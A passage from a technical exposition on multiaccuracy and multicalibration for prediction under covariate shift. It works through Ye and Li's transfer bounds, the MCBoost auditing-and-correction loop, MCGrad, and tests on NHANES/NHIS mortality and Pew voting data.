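The model in the earlier example is perfect except on a group that makes up 1% of the source, where it is off by 0.5. Its mean squared distance from the perfect model is 0.0025, so the second factor is 0.05. On a target where half the patients belong to the group, the density ratio is 50 inside the group and about 0.5 outside it, which makes the first factor about 5.02. The bound is 0.251, and the actual error is 0.25. To guarantee an error of 0.01 on this target through accuracy alone, the hospital would have to reduce the mean squared distance to about 0.000004.

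The record-number model predicts 0 for half of the young patients and 0.20 for the other half. Its mean squared distance from the perfect model is 0.8 × 0.10² = 0.008, more than three times the previous model's. But its average prediction is correct for every mix of young and old patients, as long as record numbers split evenly among the young, so it is safer for estimating averages under shifts in age even though it is less accurate.

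Ordinary models can differ in the same way as these constructed examples. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated a numerical outcome from five continuous inputs and two yes/no inputs, labelled gender and ethnicity for illustration. The formula included a sine, a square and a product of inputs, which a linear model can't represent, and the noise varied between groups. They trained linear models and random forests (averages of many decision trees) on samples of different sizes and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. The forests often had a lower squared error on test data than the linear models, but could still have a larger average error within groups.

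The likely reason is the property of least squares described earlier. If gender and ethnicity are columns of the regression, the fitted errors average to zero for men, for women and for each ethnic group, however badly the model fits otherwise. A random forest doesn't guarantee this. When Ye and Li left gender and ethnicity out of the models, the linear model's errors within groups grew. Even with both columns, the regression's errors needn't average to zero for each combination of gender and ethnicity. The simulated formula adds 0.4 for people with both characteristics, and if the four combinations are equally common, a regression without a product column is off by 0.1 in each.

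A single simulated formula can't show how often this happens with real data, but one ordinary counterexample is enough to refute the objection's assumption that lowering the squared error also corrects the averages. *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability* (2024) gives the same reason for not relying on overall accuracy: a model that is accurate overall can still perform poorly in some subpopulations.

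A more accurate model still helps on targets outside the class. In the sharper form of the proof's last step, the error that multiaccuracy doesn't control is the gap in the weights times the model's own error, and this product shrinks as the model becomes more accurate.

### Other kinds of error, and outcomes without limits

Ye and Li also extended the theorem by replacing the prediction error with a general function r(Y, f(X)), so that the same argument covers averages and quantiles. For averages, r is f(X) − Y. For the 90th percentile, r is 0.1 when the outcome is at or below the prediction and −0.9 when it is above. The average of r over a target is then the share of outcomes at or below the predictions, minus 0.90.

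Their bound measures distance by the root mean square over the source, written ‖g‖ = √E_s[g(X)²]. They assume that r is the sum of a part that may involve the prediction and a part r_2(Y) that involves only the outcome, and that the average of each part given x has a root mean square of at most K. Let h be a function for which the model has passed with tolerance α, let a be any positive constant, and let v be the weights that a propensity analyst might use for this target. Then

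|E_t[r]| ≤ K · (‖w − h/a‖ + ‖h/a − v‖) + |E_s[(v(X) − w(X)) · r_2(Y)]| + α/a.

The r_2 term is the error of the weighting estimate, and for averages it is the same as before. The proof follows the same steps, with h/a in place of c and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in the last step. Choosing the best h in the class gives the bound.

The constant a turns a test function into a density ratio, just as dividing by a subgroup's share did for the 0/1 functions. Each non-negative test function h that the model has passed corresponds to a target with density ratio h(x) / E_s[h(X)], and the model's error on that target is at most α / E_s[h(X)]. A source hospital can therefore treat its class of test functions as a list of the targets it has covered, each with its own tolerance.

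If v is in the class, the bound simplifies to the error of the weighting estimate plus K · ‖w − v‖ + α. For outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, that error is again unnecessary, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the bound ‖w − v‖ + α.

A root mean square is never smaller than an average absolute value, so for bounded outcomes this version is no improvement. In the geriatric hospital, where all patients are old, the distance to the first target's density ratio is 0.75 instead of 0.60. This version does, however, allow outcomes with no upper limit, such as costs. Ye and Li note that if the conditional averages are bounded, the average absolute distance can be used instead.

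### Subgroups inside the target

Predictions can be correct on average over the whole target and still be wrong for its subgroups. The regression on the density ratio alone matches the first target's rate of 0.45 exactly, but only because its errors cancel in a population that is 30% young and 70% old: its predictions are 0.034 too low for the young and 0.015 too high for the old. A hospital that wants separate death rates for its young and old patients needs predictions that are accurate within each group.

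The second part of Ye and Li's theorem says when multiaccuracy itself carries over to the target. Let G be a class of functions g(x), such as indicators of subgroups. The model must pass on the source for every product v(x) · g(x) of a candidate density ratio and a member of G. It is then multiaccurate over G on the target, with tolerance

α + K² · ‖w − v‖,

where v is the candidate closest to w. The proof applies the same split to E_s[w(X) · g(X) · r]. With v as the first target's density ratio and g as the indicator for the young, the regression's weighted error is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.034 = 0.01, so a test with a smaller tolerance would catch it. The price is a larger class, since a hundred candidate ratios and twenty subgroups make two thousand products.

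Ye and Li assume only that g and the conditional error each have a finite root mean square. The proof needs slightly more, because the product of two such functions can have an infinite root mean square. It is enough for either g or the conditional error to be bounded. Subgroup indicators are always bounded, so the gap doesn't affect the main use of the result.

### Several sources

The third part covers training data pooled from several sources. Suppose source m supplies a share p_m of the data, and let w_m be the density ratio of the target to that source. Re-weighting any one source by its own ratio gives the target error, so the average over all sources does too:

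E_t[r] = p_1 · E_1[w_1(X) · r] + … + p_M · E_M[w_M(X) · r].

Here E_m is the average over source m. Ye and Li bound each term as in the single-source case, with a separate constant a_m for each source. The total bound is the average of the distance terms, plus the error of the combined weighting estimate, plus α divided by the smallest a_m.

They state the condition for the pooled data, but the proof needs the model to pass within each source. An example shows the difference. Two hospitals each supply half of the data:

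| | Young | Middle-aged | Old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Hospital B | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Target | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Density ratio, target to A | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Density ratio, target to B | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average outcome minus prediction | −0.16 | 0.18 | −0.16 |

The pooled data are 37.5% young, 25% middle-aged and 37.5% old. The pooled errors, weighted by the ratio for hospital A, sum to −0.03 + 0.09 − 0.06 = 0, and the ratio for hospital B also gives zero. The model therefore has zero error on both pooled tests, so the stated bound would put its target error at zero. The actual target error is 0.25 × (−0.16) + 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.25 × (−0.16) = 0.01. A test inside hospital A with A's own ratio would have detected this error.

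The simpler remedy is to treat the pool as one source and test the density ratio of the target to the pool, which is 2/3 for the young and the old and 2 for the middle-aged. The single-source theorem then applies without changes. Pooling also requires less overlap, because the pooled ratio exists if each kind of patient in the target appears in at least one hospital, while separate ratios exist only if each kind appears in every hospital.

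## Training by auditing and correction

The guarantee is useful only if somebody can produce a model that passes for every weight function in C. The standard method repairs an existing model. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues devised it for subgroups, and Kim and colleagues use a version called MCBoost for re-weightings. The starting model can be a constant, a regression or a commercial product whose workings nobody outside the company can inspect. The method then repeats three steps on labelled source data:

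1. Search a class of functions for one whose weighted error, E_s[c(X) · (Y − f(X))], is larger than α in absolute value. This search is the audit, and the functions it covers are the *audit class*.
2. If there is no such function, stop and return f.
3. Otherwise, replace f(x) with f(x) + η · c(x), and cut off any prediction below 0 or above 1. The step size η has the same sign as the weighted error.

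A positive weighted error means that predictions are too low on average where c is large, and step 3 raises them most there.

*HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) keeps this loop but allows other measures of error in place of Y − f(X), which later makes it possible to train prediction intervals the same way. The paper gives one proof that the loop stops in all these cases.

### Why the loop ends

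A correction can spoil an earlier one, so it isn't obvious that the loop ever ends. The proof tracks a single number that falls with every correction. For averages, this number is half the mean squared error,

L(f) = ½ E_s[(Y − f(X))²].

Expanding the square after a correction gives

L(f) − L(f + ηc) = η · E_s[c(X) · (Y − f(X))] − ½ η² · E_s[c(X)²].

Suppose the weighted error is above α (if it is below −α, use −c instead), and every function in the class has a mean square of at most B. With a fixed step size of η = α / B, the first term on the right is at least α² / B and the second takes away at most α² / (2B). Each correction therefore lowers the loss by at least

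α² / (2B).

Clipping predictions to [0, 1] never raises the loss, because the outcomes lie in that range. Since the loss starts at ½ or less and can't fall below zero, training makes at most B / α² corrections.

Deng and colleagues write κ for the curvature of a general loss, and κ is ½ for the loss used here. With their step size of α / (2κB), their inequality gives a drop of ηα − κη²B = α² / (4κB). The printed proof has twice that, α² / (2κB), so the printed limit on the number of steps should be doubled. The theorem still holds because it gives the limit only to an order of magnitude.

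The limit is usually much higher than the number of corrections the loop makes. In the two-group example, the density ratio w of the first target has a mean square of 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.5625. Setting B to this value and α to 0.01 gives a limit of 25,625 corrections. The constant model starts at a loss of 0.08 and the perfect model has a loss of 0.06, so the loss can drop by at most 0.02, which reduces the limit to 1,025. If w is the only function in the class, each correction of size α / B lowers the weighted error by 0.01, and the loop stops after 24 corrections.

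Training can use the step size that lowers the loss most instead of a fixed one. This step is the weighted error divided by the mean square of c, and it removes the whole weighted error under c at once. Ye and Li use it in their analysis.

The same algebra gives a stopping rule for ordinary learning software, which reports losses but not weighted errors. In *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) prove that if no correction along functions with mean square up to M can lower the mean squared error by γ or more, every weighted error is at most √(γM). For a tolerance of 0.01 on the first target, the analyst must therefore continue training until no correction along w lowers the mean squared error by more than about 0.00004, so a run that stops when improvements look negligible may easily stop too soon.

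### A worked example

The constant model predicts 0.20 for everybody, and its weighted error under w is 0.25. The best step size is 0.25 / 2.5625, or about 0.0976. The correction adds 0.0976 × 0.375 = 0.037 to the prediction for the young and 0.0976 × 3.5 = 0.341 to the prediction for the old. The new predictions are 0.237 and 0.541. Their average over the target is exactly 0.45 before rounding, the true rate.

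Both predictions are still wrong, since the true rates are 0.10 and 0.60. The source average, which was correct at 0.20, is now 0.298, so the source hospital would overestimate its own death rate by almost half. If w were the only function in the class, the loop would stop here, because the model has passed the only test.

The class should therefore include the constant function 1, which represents the source itself. Including it keeps the average prediction correct on the source and on mixtures of the source and the planned target. The third hospital is such a mixture, and the once-corrected model predicts a rate of 0.359 there instead of 0.30.

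With both functions in the class, the loop alternates between them:

| Corrections so far | Last function used | Young | Old | Source average | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | w | 0.237 | 0.541 | 0.298 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.444 | 0.200 | 0.352 |
| 3 | w | 0.153 | 0.577 | 0.238 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.115 | 0.539 | 0.200 | 0.412 |
| 7 | w | 0.108 | 0.597 | 0.206 | 0.450 |
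| True rates | | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.450 |

After seven corrections, both weighted errors are below 0.01 and the loop stops. Each correction partly undoes the one before, because both functions are positive for everybody. If the class instead contained one indicator for the young and one for the old, two corrections would be enough.

Least squares with both columns gives the same answer without a loop, so correcting one function at a time is only useful when the class is too large for a regression. In that case, the proof also bounds the model's complexity, because the final model is the starting model plus at most B / α² functions.

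### What the audit can find

Searching a large class is harder than comparing two weighted errors, which is trivial. Deng and colleagues leave the search to an unspecified learning algorithm and count each call to it as one unit of computation. They note that the search is at least as hard as *agnostic learning*, which means finding the rule in a class that agrees best with some labels, without assuming that any rule agrees with them well.

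To see why, take a model that predicts ½ for everybody, and recode the outcome as Z = 2Y − 1, which is 1 for patients who have it and −1 for the rest. Then

E_s[c(X) · (Y − ½)] = ½ E_s[c(X) · Z].

Finding a function with a large weighted error is the same as finding a function that correlates with the labels, so a method that could audit every model could also solve agnostic learning. With forty yes/no inputs, there are 3⁴⁰ (about 12 quintillion) rules that require some inputs to be present, require others to be absent and ignore the rest. Only about 1.5 million of these rules use exactly four inputs. A computer can check those one by one, but that check doesn't cover rules that use five.

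Ye and Li object that Deng and colleagues' loop is more of a sketch than an algorithm, because an exhaustive check is only practical for a finite class, such as a fixed list of groups. In practice, an analyst turns the audit into a regression. She computes the error Y − f(X) for every labelled record and fits a second model to predict it from the inputs. If the second model predicts the errors successfully, its output is a weight function under which they don't average to zero, and the correction adds a fraction of that output to f. Kim and colleagues fit the errors with ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients) or with decision trees. Ridge regression has an exact solution that takes one matrix calculation, while trees are grown one split at a time by choosing the best split available at each step.

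Ridge regression searches linear functions, and trees search step functions. Neither searches the exponential weights that come from logistic propensity scores, so each can miss errors that matter on a target.

In the earlier source with four equal groups defined by old age and diabetes, a regression on both characteristics predicts 40%, 20% or 0%. Its errors are +10 percentage points for old patients with diabetes, −10 for patients with one characteristic and +10 for those with neither. A linear audit does not detect these errors, because the errors of a least-squares regression are already uncorrelated with its columns. A tree may also fail, because the average error is zero among old patients, young patients, patients with diabetes and patients without it. The first split therefore gains nothing, and a tree that splits only when there is a gain stops before the second split, which would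 have separated all four groups.

As Ye and Li describe it, MCBoost also sorts records into buckets by their current prediction and audits each bucket separately. The three predictions of this regression fall into three buckets, with average errors of +10, −10 and +10 points. Even an audit that can only compute averages now finds these errors, and three corrections remove them all. The weights in such an audit depend on the prediction as well as the inputs, so the loop works towards multicalibration.

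When corrections use buckets, the finished model has to apply them to a new patient's prediction in order, because the bucket at each step depends on the prediction after the previous one. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) notes that published pseudocode leaves this out. The paper's implementation saves every update to a list and replays the list on new records. A source hospital that publishes a corrected model must publish that list too.

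Ye and Li compared constant, linear and tree audits in the earlier simulation with gender and ethnicity. When the algorithm didn't split the data by group, linear and tree audits reduced both the error within groups and the squared error much more than constant audits, which achieved little. Splitting by gender and ethnicity made constant audits effective at removing average errors in those groups. The number of buckets hardly mattered. When they withheld gender and ethnicity from the audit and didn't split by group, no method could correct the errors between groups, because nothing in the audit distinguished the groups.

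Ye and Li also tested re-weightings and subgroups based on nonlinear functions of two inputs, which they had not specified to the algorithm. Tree audits reduced the average error substantially, while constant and linear audits had a limited effect. The simulated formula is nonlinear, which favours trees, so this isn't evidence that trees are better in general. Still, they sensibly advise analysts who know what shifts to expect to build the audit class around them, and those who know little to use trees as the safer choice.

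### From the audited functions to the covered ones

A model that passes the audit for some functions also passes for their sums, so an audit class can protect against many more shifts than it contains. Earlier work mostly assumed that the covered class was the same as the audit class, or left it unspecified. Ye and Li identify the covered class as F, which contains every weighted sum of functions from the audit class and the limits of such sums. If the loop runs forever with the best step sizes and the corrections settle down, the model converges to one whose weighted error is zero for every function in F.

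Corrections can reach any model that differs from the starting model by a function in F. For squared loss, the limit of the loop is the reachable model closest to the perfect model in mean squared distance, which is the projection of the perfect model onto the set of reachable models. For other convex losses, the limit is the reachable model with the lowest loss.

The starting model matters if the audit class F is small. When F contains only w, a loop that starts at 0.20 ends with predictions of 0.237 and 0.541 for the two age groups. A loop that starts at zero ends at 0.066 and 0.615, the same as the regression on w alone. Both models are right on average for the first target, but their averages differ for any target with a different age mix. Adding the constant to F makes it contain every function of age group, and both loops then converge to 0.10 and 0.60.

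If the audit class consists of all linear functions of the inputs, F is no larger than that class, since sums of linear functions are linear. More corrections therefore won't extend the protection, and the analyst has to add columns to the inputs to extend it. Adding trees does enlarge F. A tree with one split on age takes two values, and a sum of k such trees can take k + 1. Ten trees with two levels of splits each can divide the records into up to about a million cells. In the limit, sums of trees can approximate smooth density ratios, including the exponential ones, at least over a bounded range of inputs.

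Real loops stop early, and the guarantee is then weaker. Ye and Li divide each weighted error by the root mean square of its function, and stop when the largest value found is below α. They prove that, with enough data, the weighted error for any w in F is then at most

‖w‖ · 2α / κ,

where ‖w‖ is the root mean square of w. The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures the quality of the search: each audit must find a function whose normalised error is at least κ times the largest in F. In the two-group example with both functions, κ is 0.78, because a weighted sum of w and 1 would always show a somewhat larger error than either function alone. With α = 0.01, the bound for the first target is 1.60 × 0.02 / 0.78 = 0.041.

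Nobody can measure κ on a large class, because this would require knowing the largest error in F, which the search may have missed even when the audit finds nothing. If the remaining error is spread evenly over 100 uncorrelated functions, each one shows only a tenth of the total, so κ is 0.1 and the bound above rises to 0.32.

The same constant determines how fast the loop converges. For smooth losses, Ye and Li show that the excess loss over the limit falls at least as fast as 1 / T after T corrections. For squared loss, the excess shrinks by a constant factor each time, and a direct calculation shows that this factor is at most 1 − κ². In the example, this bound is 0.39, and the first correction matches it by reducing the mean squared error from 0.16 to 0.1356, towards a limit of 0.12. The constants in Ye and Li's paper give a weaker bound of 0.85. With κ = 0.1, the direct calculation gives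 0.99, and a hundredfold reduction in the excess could take about 460 corrections instead of five.

### Noise, sample size and early stopping

The proofs so far use exact averages over the source, but a hospital has only a sample. With weights from the first target's density ratio, even a perfect model's weighted error has a standard error of 0.024 in a sample of 1,000 patients. With a tolerance of α = 0.01, the perfect model would fail the test about two times in three, and the loop would then change a model that needs no correction. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 requires about 24,000 patients. The tolerance should therefore not be much smaller than the standard error of the audit.

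Ye and Li give the number of records that suffices for the loop to stop and for its stopping rule to be valid. Up to a constant factor, it is

(log(T / δ) + V) / α²,

where T is the number of corrections, δ the permitted probability of failure and V the VC dimension of the audit class, a standard measure of how rich a class is. If the analyst draws a fresh sample for each audit, the requirement is multiplied by T.

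Hospitals can rarely get fresh samples, but when they reuse records, the model adapts to those records after a few corrections. Deng and colleagues recommend special techniques for reusing data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon replace V in their bound with the complexity of the whole corrected model, which grows with every round. An analyst who audits the same records hundreds of times should use this more cautious calculation or keep a separate sample for a final check.

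Using buckets requires even more records, because each bucket must contain enough of them. With ten buckets and four groups, 1,000 patients average 25 per cell, so an outcome rate of 20% has a standard error of 8 percentage points. According to Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, standard loops need about 1 / ε⁴ records for a multicalibration error of ε. The best possible rate is about 1 / ε³, but the methods known to achieve it are quite different and rely on algorithms for data that arrive one record at a time.

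In theory, correction can't make predictions less accurate, because every correction lowers the squared loss on the source. According to *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023), the drawback is a more complex model, not a higher loss. Yet in Ye and Li's simulation, more groups and finer buckets improved calibration but could slightly raise the squared error. The two findings are compatible because the theory is about exact averages, whereas a finite sample divided into many cells gives noisy corrections. At its best stopping point, the corrected model still had a lower squared error than the uncorrected one, but ordinary boosting, which uses all of its data to reduce the squared error, had a lower error than both.

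The loop must stop before it starts to fit noise. Ye and Li found that the best stopping point depended on the sum of all step sizes so far, and hardly on the size of each step. If ten steps of 0.1 were best, about a hundred steps of 0.01 would be too. The best sum rose with the sample size. Of the stopping rules they tried, three-fold cross-validation worked well in all settings. Rules that wait for several rounds without improvement did slightly worse, because they set aside additional data for monitoring.

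### Software, and when correction pays

The R package mcboost implements the basic loop. The largest published use of this method is at Meta, which applies the open-source software described in *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) to hundreds of its models. Together, these models make more than a million corrected predictions per second.

MCGrad works without a list of groups from the analyst. It trains boosted decision trees on the chosen inputs, with the current prediction as an extra column. A tree that splits on both can represent a weight function such as "old patients with a prediction above 0.5". One round roughly balances the errors with respect to the old predictions, but it also changes the predictions, so the software adds the new ones as a column and trains again. It stops when the loss on held-out data rises, and keeps the original model if the first round doesn't help.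 In tests on 11 public datasets, the multicalibration error more than doubled on six of them when the software was limited to one round.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analysed this design and found that it needs to round predictions into buckets only once, at the end, not between rounds. But the trees then have to be rich enough to pick out ranges of predictions themselves, and richer trees need more data.

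On the same datasets, with a logistic regression as the starting model, Tax and colleagues measured miscalibration over a very large set of groups that nobody had specified to the algorithms. MCGrad reduced it by 56% on average. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced it by 1.4% and made it worse on four datasets. On short lists of groups given to the older methods in advance, the gap was smaller, with reductions of 54% for MCGrad, 51% for a method based on shallow trees and 36% for the original algorithm.

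Prediction times differ much more. With 1,000 groups, MCGrad took about 20 microseconds per prediction, the shallow-tree method about 1,300 and the original algorithm about 5,000. The difference matters for a website, but not for a hospital that runs its model once a day.

MCGrad's developers were testing their own product, but they also report results from live systems. In randomised comparisons on 27 models, the MCGrad version did significantly better than the existing version for 24 of them. The existing versions already used Platt scaling, which adjusts all predictions with a single logistic curve. On another platform, MCGrad lowered the log loss of 88.7% of 120 models.

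Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models on that platform that got worse. They mostly found mistakes in how engineers had specified the training and test data, and in some cases the two sets clearly came from different populations. Held-out source data can show that a correction helps on the source, but not that it helps on a target. All of these tests measured calibration on data meant to resemble the training data, so they are evidence that the loop works at scale but not that its models transfer.

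Correction also uses data that could otherwise go to the original training. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cite experiments by Hansen and colleagues in which, on some benchmark tasks, using all the records for training worked better than holding some back for multicalibration. Models trained to be calibrated in the ordinary sense, for example with isotonic regression (a rising step function fitted to the predictions), were better multicalibrated than models corrected after training. The results for MCGrad also suggest that correction needs a lot of data, since the error fell by 93% on a dataset with 3.2 million records, but only by 4% on one with 30,000 and 3% on one with 11,000.

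A source hospital with a few thousand patients should therefore start with a regression that includes columns for the shifts it expects, and use the audit mainly to test the model. Correction is more attractive when the hospital has many labelled records or uses a supplier's model that it can't retrain.

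## Tests on population averages: mortality, voting and text labels

To test whether a corrected model works on a different population, researchers need a target whose outcomes they know but withhold from the model until it has made its estimate. Kim and colleagues ran two such tests of their theorem, one on deaths and one on voting. Researchers later studied the same question for the labels that language models give to texts.

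### Mortality in two national surveys

Kim and colleagues used 20,050 adults from the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which ran in the United States from 1988 to 1994, as the source. The target was 19,738 people from the 1994 National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with survey weights. Death certificates show who in either survey died within 15 years. The models could use ten inputs: age, sex, ethnicity, marital status, education, family income, region, smoking, health and body mass index.

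In NHANES, 27.67% of participants died within 15 years, compared with 17.57% in the NHIS. Much of this gap is due to age, since people aged 75 and over make up 13.69% of NHANES but 6.75% of the NHIS. Weighting the NHANES age groups to match their NHIS shares lowers the death rate to about 20.6%, which closes around 70% of the gap. NHANES participants still died more often within every age group. Differences in income, health or other inputs may explain this. But follow-up also began earlier for many NHANES participants, when death rates may have been higher, and weighting by the ten inputs would not correct for that.

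Kim and colleagues compared these estimates:

- *Source average*: the NHANES death rate for the same group, unchanged.
- *Weighting, one score*: inverse propensity weighting with a single score for the whole shift from NHANES to the NHIS.
- *Weighting, score per group*: the same method, with a new score for each group.
- *Hybrid*: a random forest trained on NHANES records, weighted to resemble the NHIS.
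- *Plain forest*: a random forest trained on unweighted NHANES records.
- *Corrected forest*: the plain forest after MCBoost, with ridge regression as the audit and only NHANES data for the corrections.

Only the weighting methods and the hybrid use NHIS records for fitting.

Each method estimated the death rate in the whole NHIS and in twelve groups within it, with each group treated as a separate target. The table gives the errors in percentage points, which are negative where the estimate was too low. The last two rows are calculated from the absolute values of the twelve group errors.

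| Target | True rate (%) | Source average | Weighting, one score | Weighting, score per group | Hybrid | Plain forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 10.10 | 2.37 | | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Men | 18.77 | 11.80 | 2.51 | 0.91 | −1.34 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
| Women | 16.48 | 8.63 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 5.18 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
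| Age 25–44 | 3.86 | 1.84 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Age 45–64 | 17.66 | 5.05 | −0.75 | −0.41 | 0.04 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| Age 65–69 | 45.52 | 3.09 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −5.40 | −3.52 | −1.99 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | 4.21 | −1.36 | 0.47 | −4.07 | −3.02 | 0.61 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25 | 4.22 | 3.53 | 2.85 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
| White | 18.70 | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | 4.14 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −1.30 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
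| Hispanic | 10.18 | 8.20 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Other | 8.96 | 6.66 | −0.02 | −3.54 | 2.44 | 3.52 | −2.06 |
| Average size, 12 groups | | 6.50 | 2.02 | 1.66 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 1.11 |
| Largest, 12 groups | | 18.55 | 4.23 | 5.23 | 5.40 | 6.03 | 2.19 |

Across the whole NHIS, the correction cut the forest's error from 1.11 to 0.52 points. Only the hybrid had a smaller error, 0.35 points, partly because its errors for different age groups cancel. Its estimate is 5.18 points too high for the youngest group and 4 to 5 points too low for people between 65 and 74.

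The corrected forest's errors were more even across groups than those of the other methods. None exceeded 2.19 points, whereas every other method had at least one error above 4. The corrected forest did better than the plain forest in eleven of the twelve groups, better than single-score weighting in nine, and better than weighting with a separate score for each group in seven. These comparisons are not independent, since the groups overlap and all come from the same pair of surveys. Still, one model did about as well as methods that needed a separate regression for each target, as expected from the theorem.

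The corrected forest did badly on people aged 18 to 24, estimating their death rate at 3.99% when the true rate is 2.23%, an error of 1.76 points. Weighting with one score was almost exactly right, and even the unadjusted source average was slightly better than the corrected forest. The plain forest was far worse, at 8.26%. Forests average over records that are only roughly similar, which tends to raise very low rates and lower high ones. Ridge regression can remove the part of this error that is linear in the inputs. But mortality rises slowly until middle age and then steeply, so if age is a single column, a linear audit will probably miss some of the error at the young end. An error of this size also has little effect on an average over everyone, because 1.76 points in a group that makes up 14% of the source changes the average by only about 0.24 points.

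Among people aged 75 and over, the correction raised the error from 0.51 to 2.19 points. Both weighting estimates, which rely directly on how often old NHANES participants died, are also too high for this group, by 2.85 and 3.53 points. One explanation is that comparable people in the NHIS died somewhat less often. A model that reproduces the source more faithfully would then do worse on the target, and the plain forest, which was about 3 points too low for people aged 65 to 74, may have come close by accident.

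Propensity weighting's overall error in the top row is larger than it needs to be. Combining its six age-group errors using the NHIS's age shares gives −0.33 points instead of 2.37, so most of the overall error must come from weights that gave the age groups the wrong shares. The same calculation with ethnic groups gives 2.38, so the weights apparently got the ethnic mix right. A logistic score with age as a single column can make the population younger on average, but it can't match the share of every age group. An analyst who compared the weighted age shares with the real ones would notice the mismatch and add columns for age groups, which might make her estimate as good as the corrected forest's.

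The table also leaves out an ordinary regression for the outcome. Least squares already removes the errors a linear audit detects, so a regression on the same ten inputs might have matched the corrected forest with much less effort.

The table also doesn't give standard errors, but we can estimate the noise roughly. In a simple random sample of 19,738 people, a death rate of 17.57% has a standard error of 0.27 points, and survey weights usually make it larger. If the real rate were half a point higher, the hybrid's error would be −0.15 and the corrected forest's 0.02, which would reverse their ranking. The plain forest would match the corrected one only if the real rate were about 0.8 points higher, which is much less likely. In a group of 1,000 people, about the size of the 65 to 69 group, the standard error is 1.6 points, so small differences between methods in a single group are weak evidence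 that one is better.

### Voting under amplified shifts

In the voting study, Kim and colleagues could control the shift, whereas in the mortality study it was set by the differences between the two surveys. They used 31,319 online interviews from the Pew Research Center with people who had opted in to a panel, and Pew's reference population of 20,000, which combines several high-quality surveys. The outcome was whether a person voted in the 2014 midterm election, and the inputs were age, sex, education, ethnicity and census division.

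They first fitted a propensity score between the panel and the reference population. Then they raised its odds to a power q, so that the target's density ratio is proportional to

w(x)^q.

When q = 0, there is no shift. When q = 1, the target has the estimated make-up of the reference population, and larger values exaggerate its difference from the source. In the two-group hospital example, raising q from 1 to 2 increases the share of old patients in the target from 70% to 96%.

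In slides on the study, Kim and colleagues explain that they drew the target's records from the panel itself, with these weights, so the true voting rate of every target is known. Covariate shift holds by construction because selection depends only on the inputs, and overlap holds because every target record comes from the panel. This isolates the question that the theorem addresses, but it also makes the test easier than most real transfers, where neither condition is certain.

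They repeated the procedure with three kinds of propensity score: a logistic regression, a logistic regression with all pairwise products of the inputs, and a decision tree. This let them compare cases where the shape of the shift matches the audit with cases where it doesn't.

The error from using the source average unchanged grew linearly with q under all three kinds of shift. Inverse propensity weighting, with a score fitted by logistic regression, was nearly unbiased even at extreme shifts. This is unsurprising for the simplest kind of shift, because raising the odds of a logistic score to the power q multiplies its coefficients by q, so the true score is still logistic and logistic regression can represent it.

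However, the weighting estimates varied a lot from sample to sample, especially under the logistic shifts, because a few records come to dominate them. Under a standard approximation, n weighted records carry about as much information as n / E_s[w(X)²] unweighted ones. Suppose the logarithm of the density ratio is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 when q = 1. Then E_s[w(X)²] is exp(q²), and 31,319 weighted interviews are equivalent to about 11,500 unweighted ones at q = 1, about 570 at q = 2 and only 4 at q = 3. Pew's inputs are mostly categories, which keeps the weights bounded, so the real loss would be smaller.

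The usual remedy is to *trim* the weights, which means capping them at a maximum. Kim and colleagues found that this considerably reduced the variance but increased the error at extreme shifts. The error increases because trimming moves the estimate back towards the source when the target is far from it. In the hospital example, if we cap the old patients' weight at 2 and leave the young at 0.375, the weighted average death rate is 270 / 700, or 0.386, instead of 0.45.

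The error of a plain random forest also grew linearly with q, though only slowly under the tree-shaped shift. Training the forest on weighted records helped, but considerable bias remained under the logistic shifts. The forest corrected with ridge regression had a low error overall, competitive with propensity weighting. Its variance was reasonable because imputation needs no extreme weights.

The forest corrected with decision trees had a low error under the tree-shaped shift but a considerable error under both logistic shifts. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the match between the audit class and the true shift, and the structure of the weights supports this explanation. A decision tree gives every record in a leaf the same propensity score. Raising the odds to a power changes the value in each leaf but not the leaf boundaries, so the density ratio is still a combination of the same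 leaf indicators, however large q is. A tree audit searches for this kind of function.

A logistic shift multiplies the weight by a separate factor for each input. With five yes/no inputs that each double the weight, the records fall into 32 cells whose weights range from 1 to 32 before rescaling. At q = 2 the range is 1 to 1,024. A tree with two levels of splits divides the records into only four groups, and its splits are fitted to errors in the source, where the cells with the largest weights may be nearly empty. The loop probably stops long before it has added enough trees to approximate such weights.

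The set of linear functions doesn't include the exponential weights either, so the theorem alone doesn't explain why ridge regression did well. It probably did well partly because a linear correction can use all the inputs at once, and because the forest's errors mostly rose or fell steadily with each input, unlike those in the example with old age and diabetes.

The voting study counts against Ye and Li's advice that trees are the safer choice when little is known about future shifts. An analyst who followed that advice would have picked the audit that failed under two of the three shifts. Since she can't know the shape of a future shift, it would be safer to audit with both linear functions and trees, though this would require more data to keep noise out of the corrections.

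### Counting categories with an imperfect classifier

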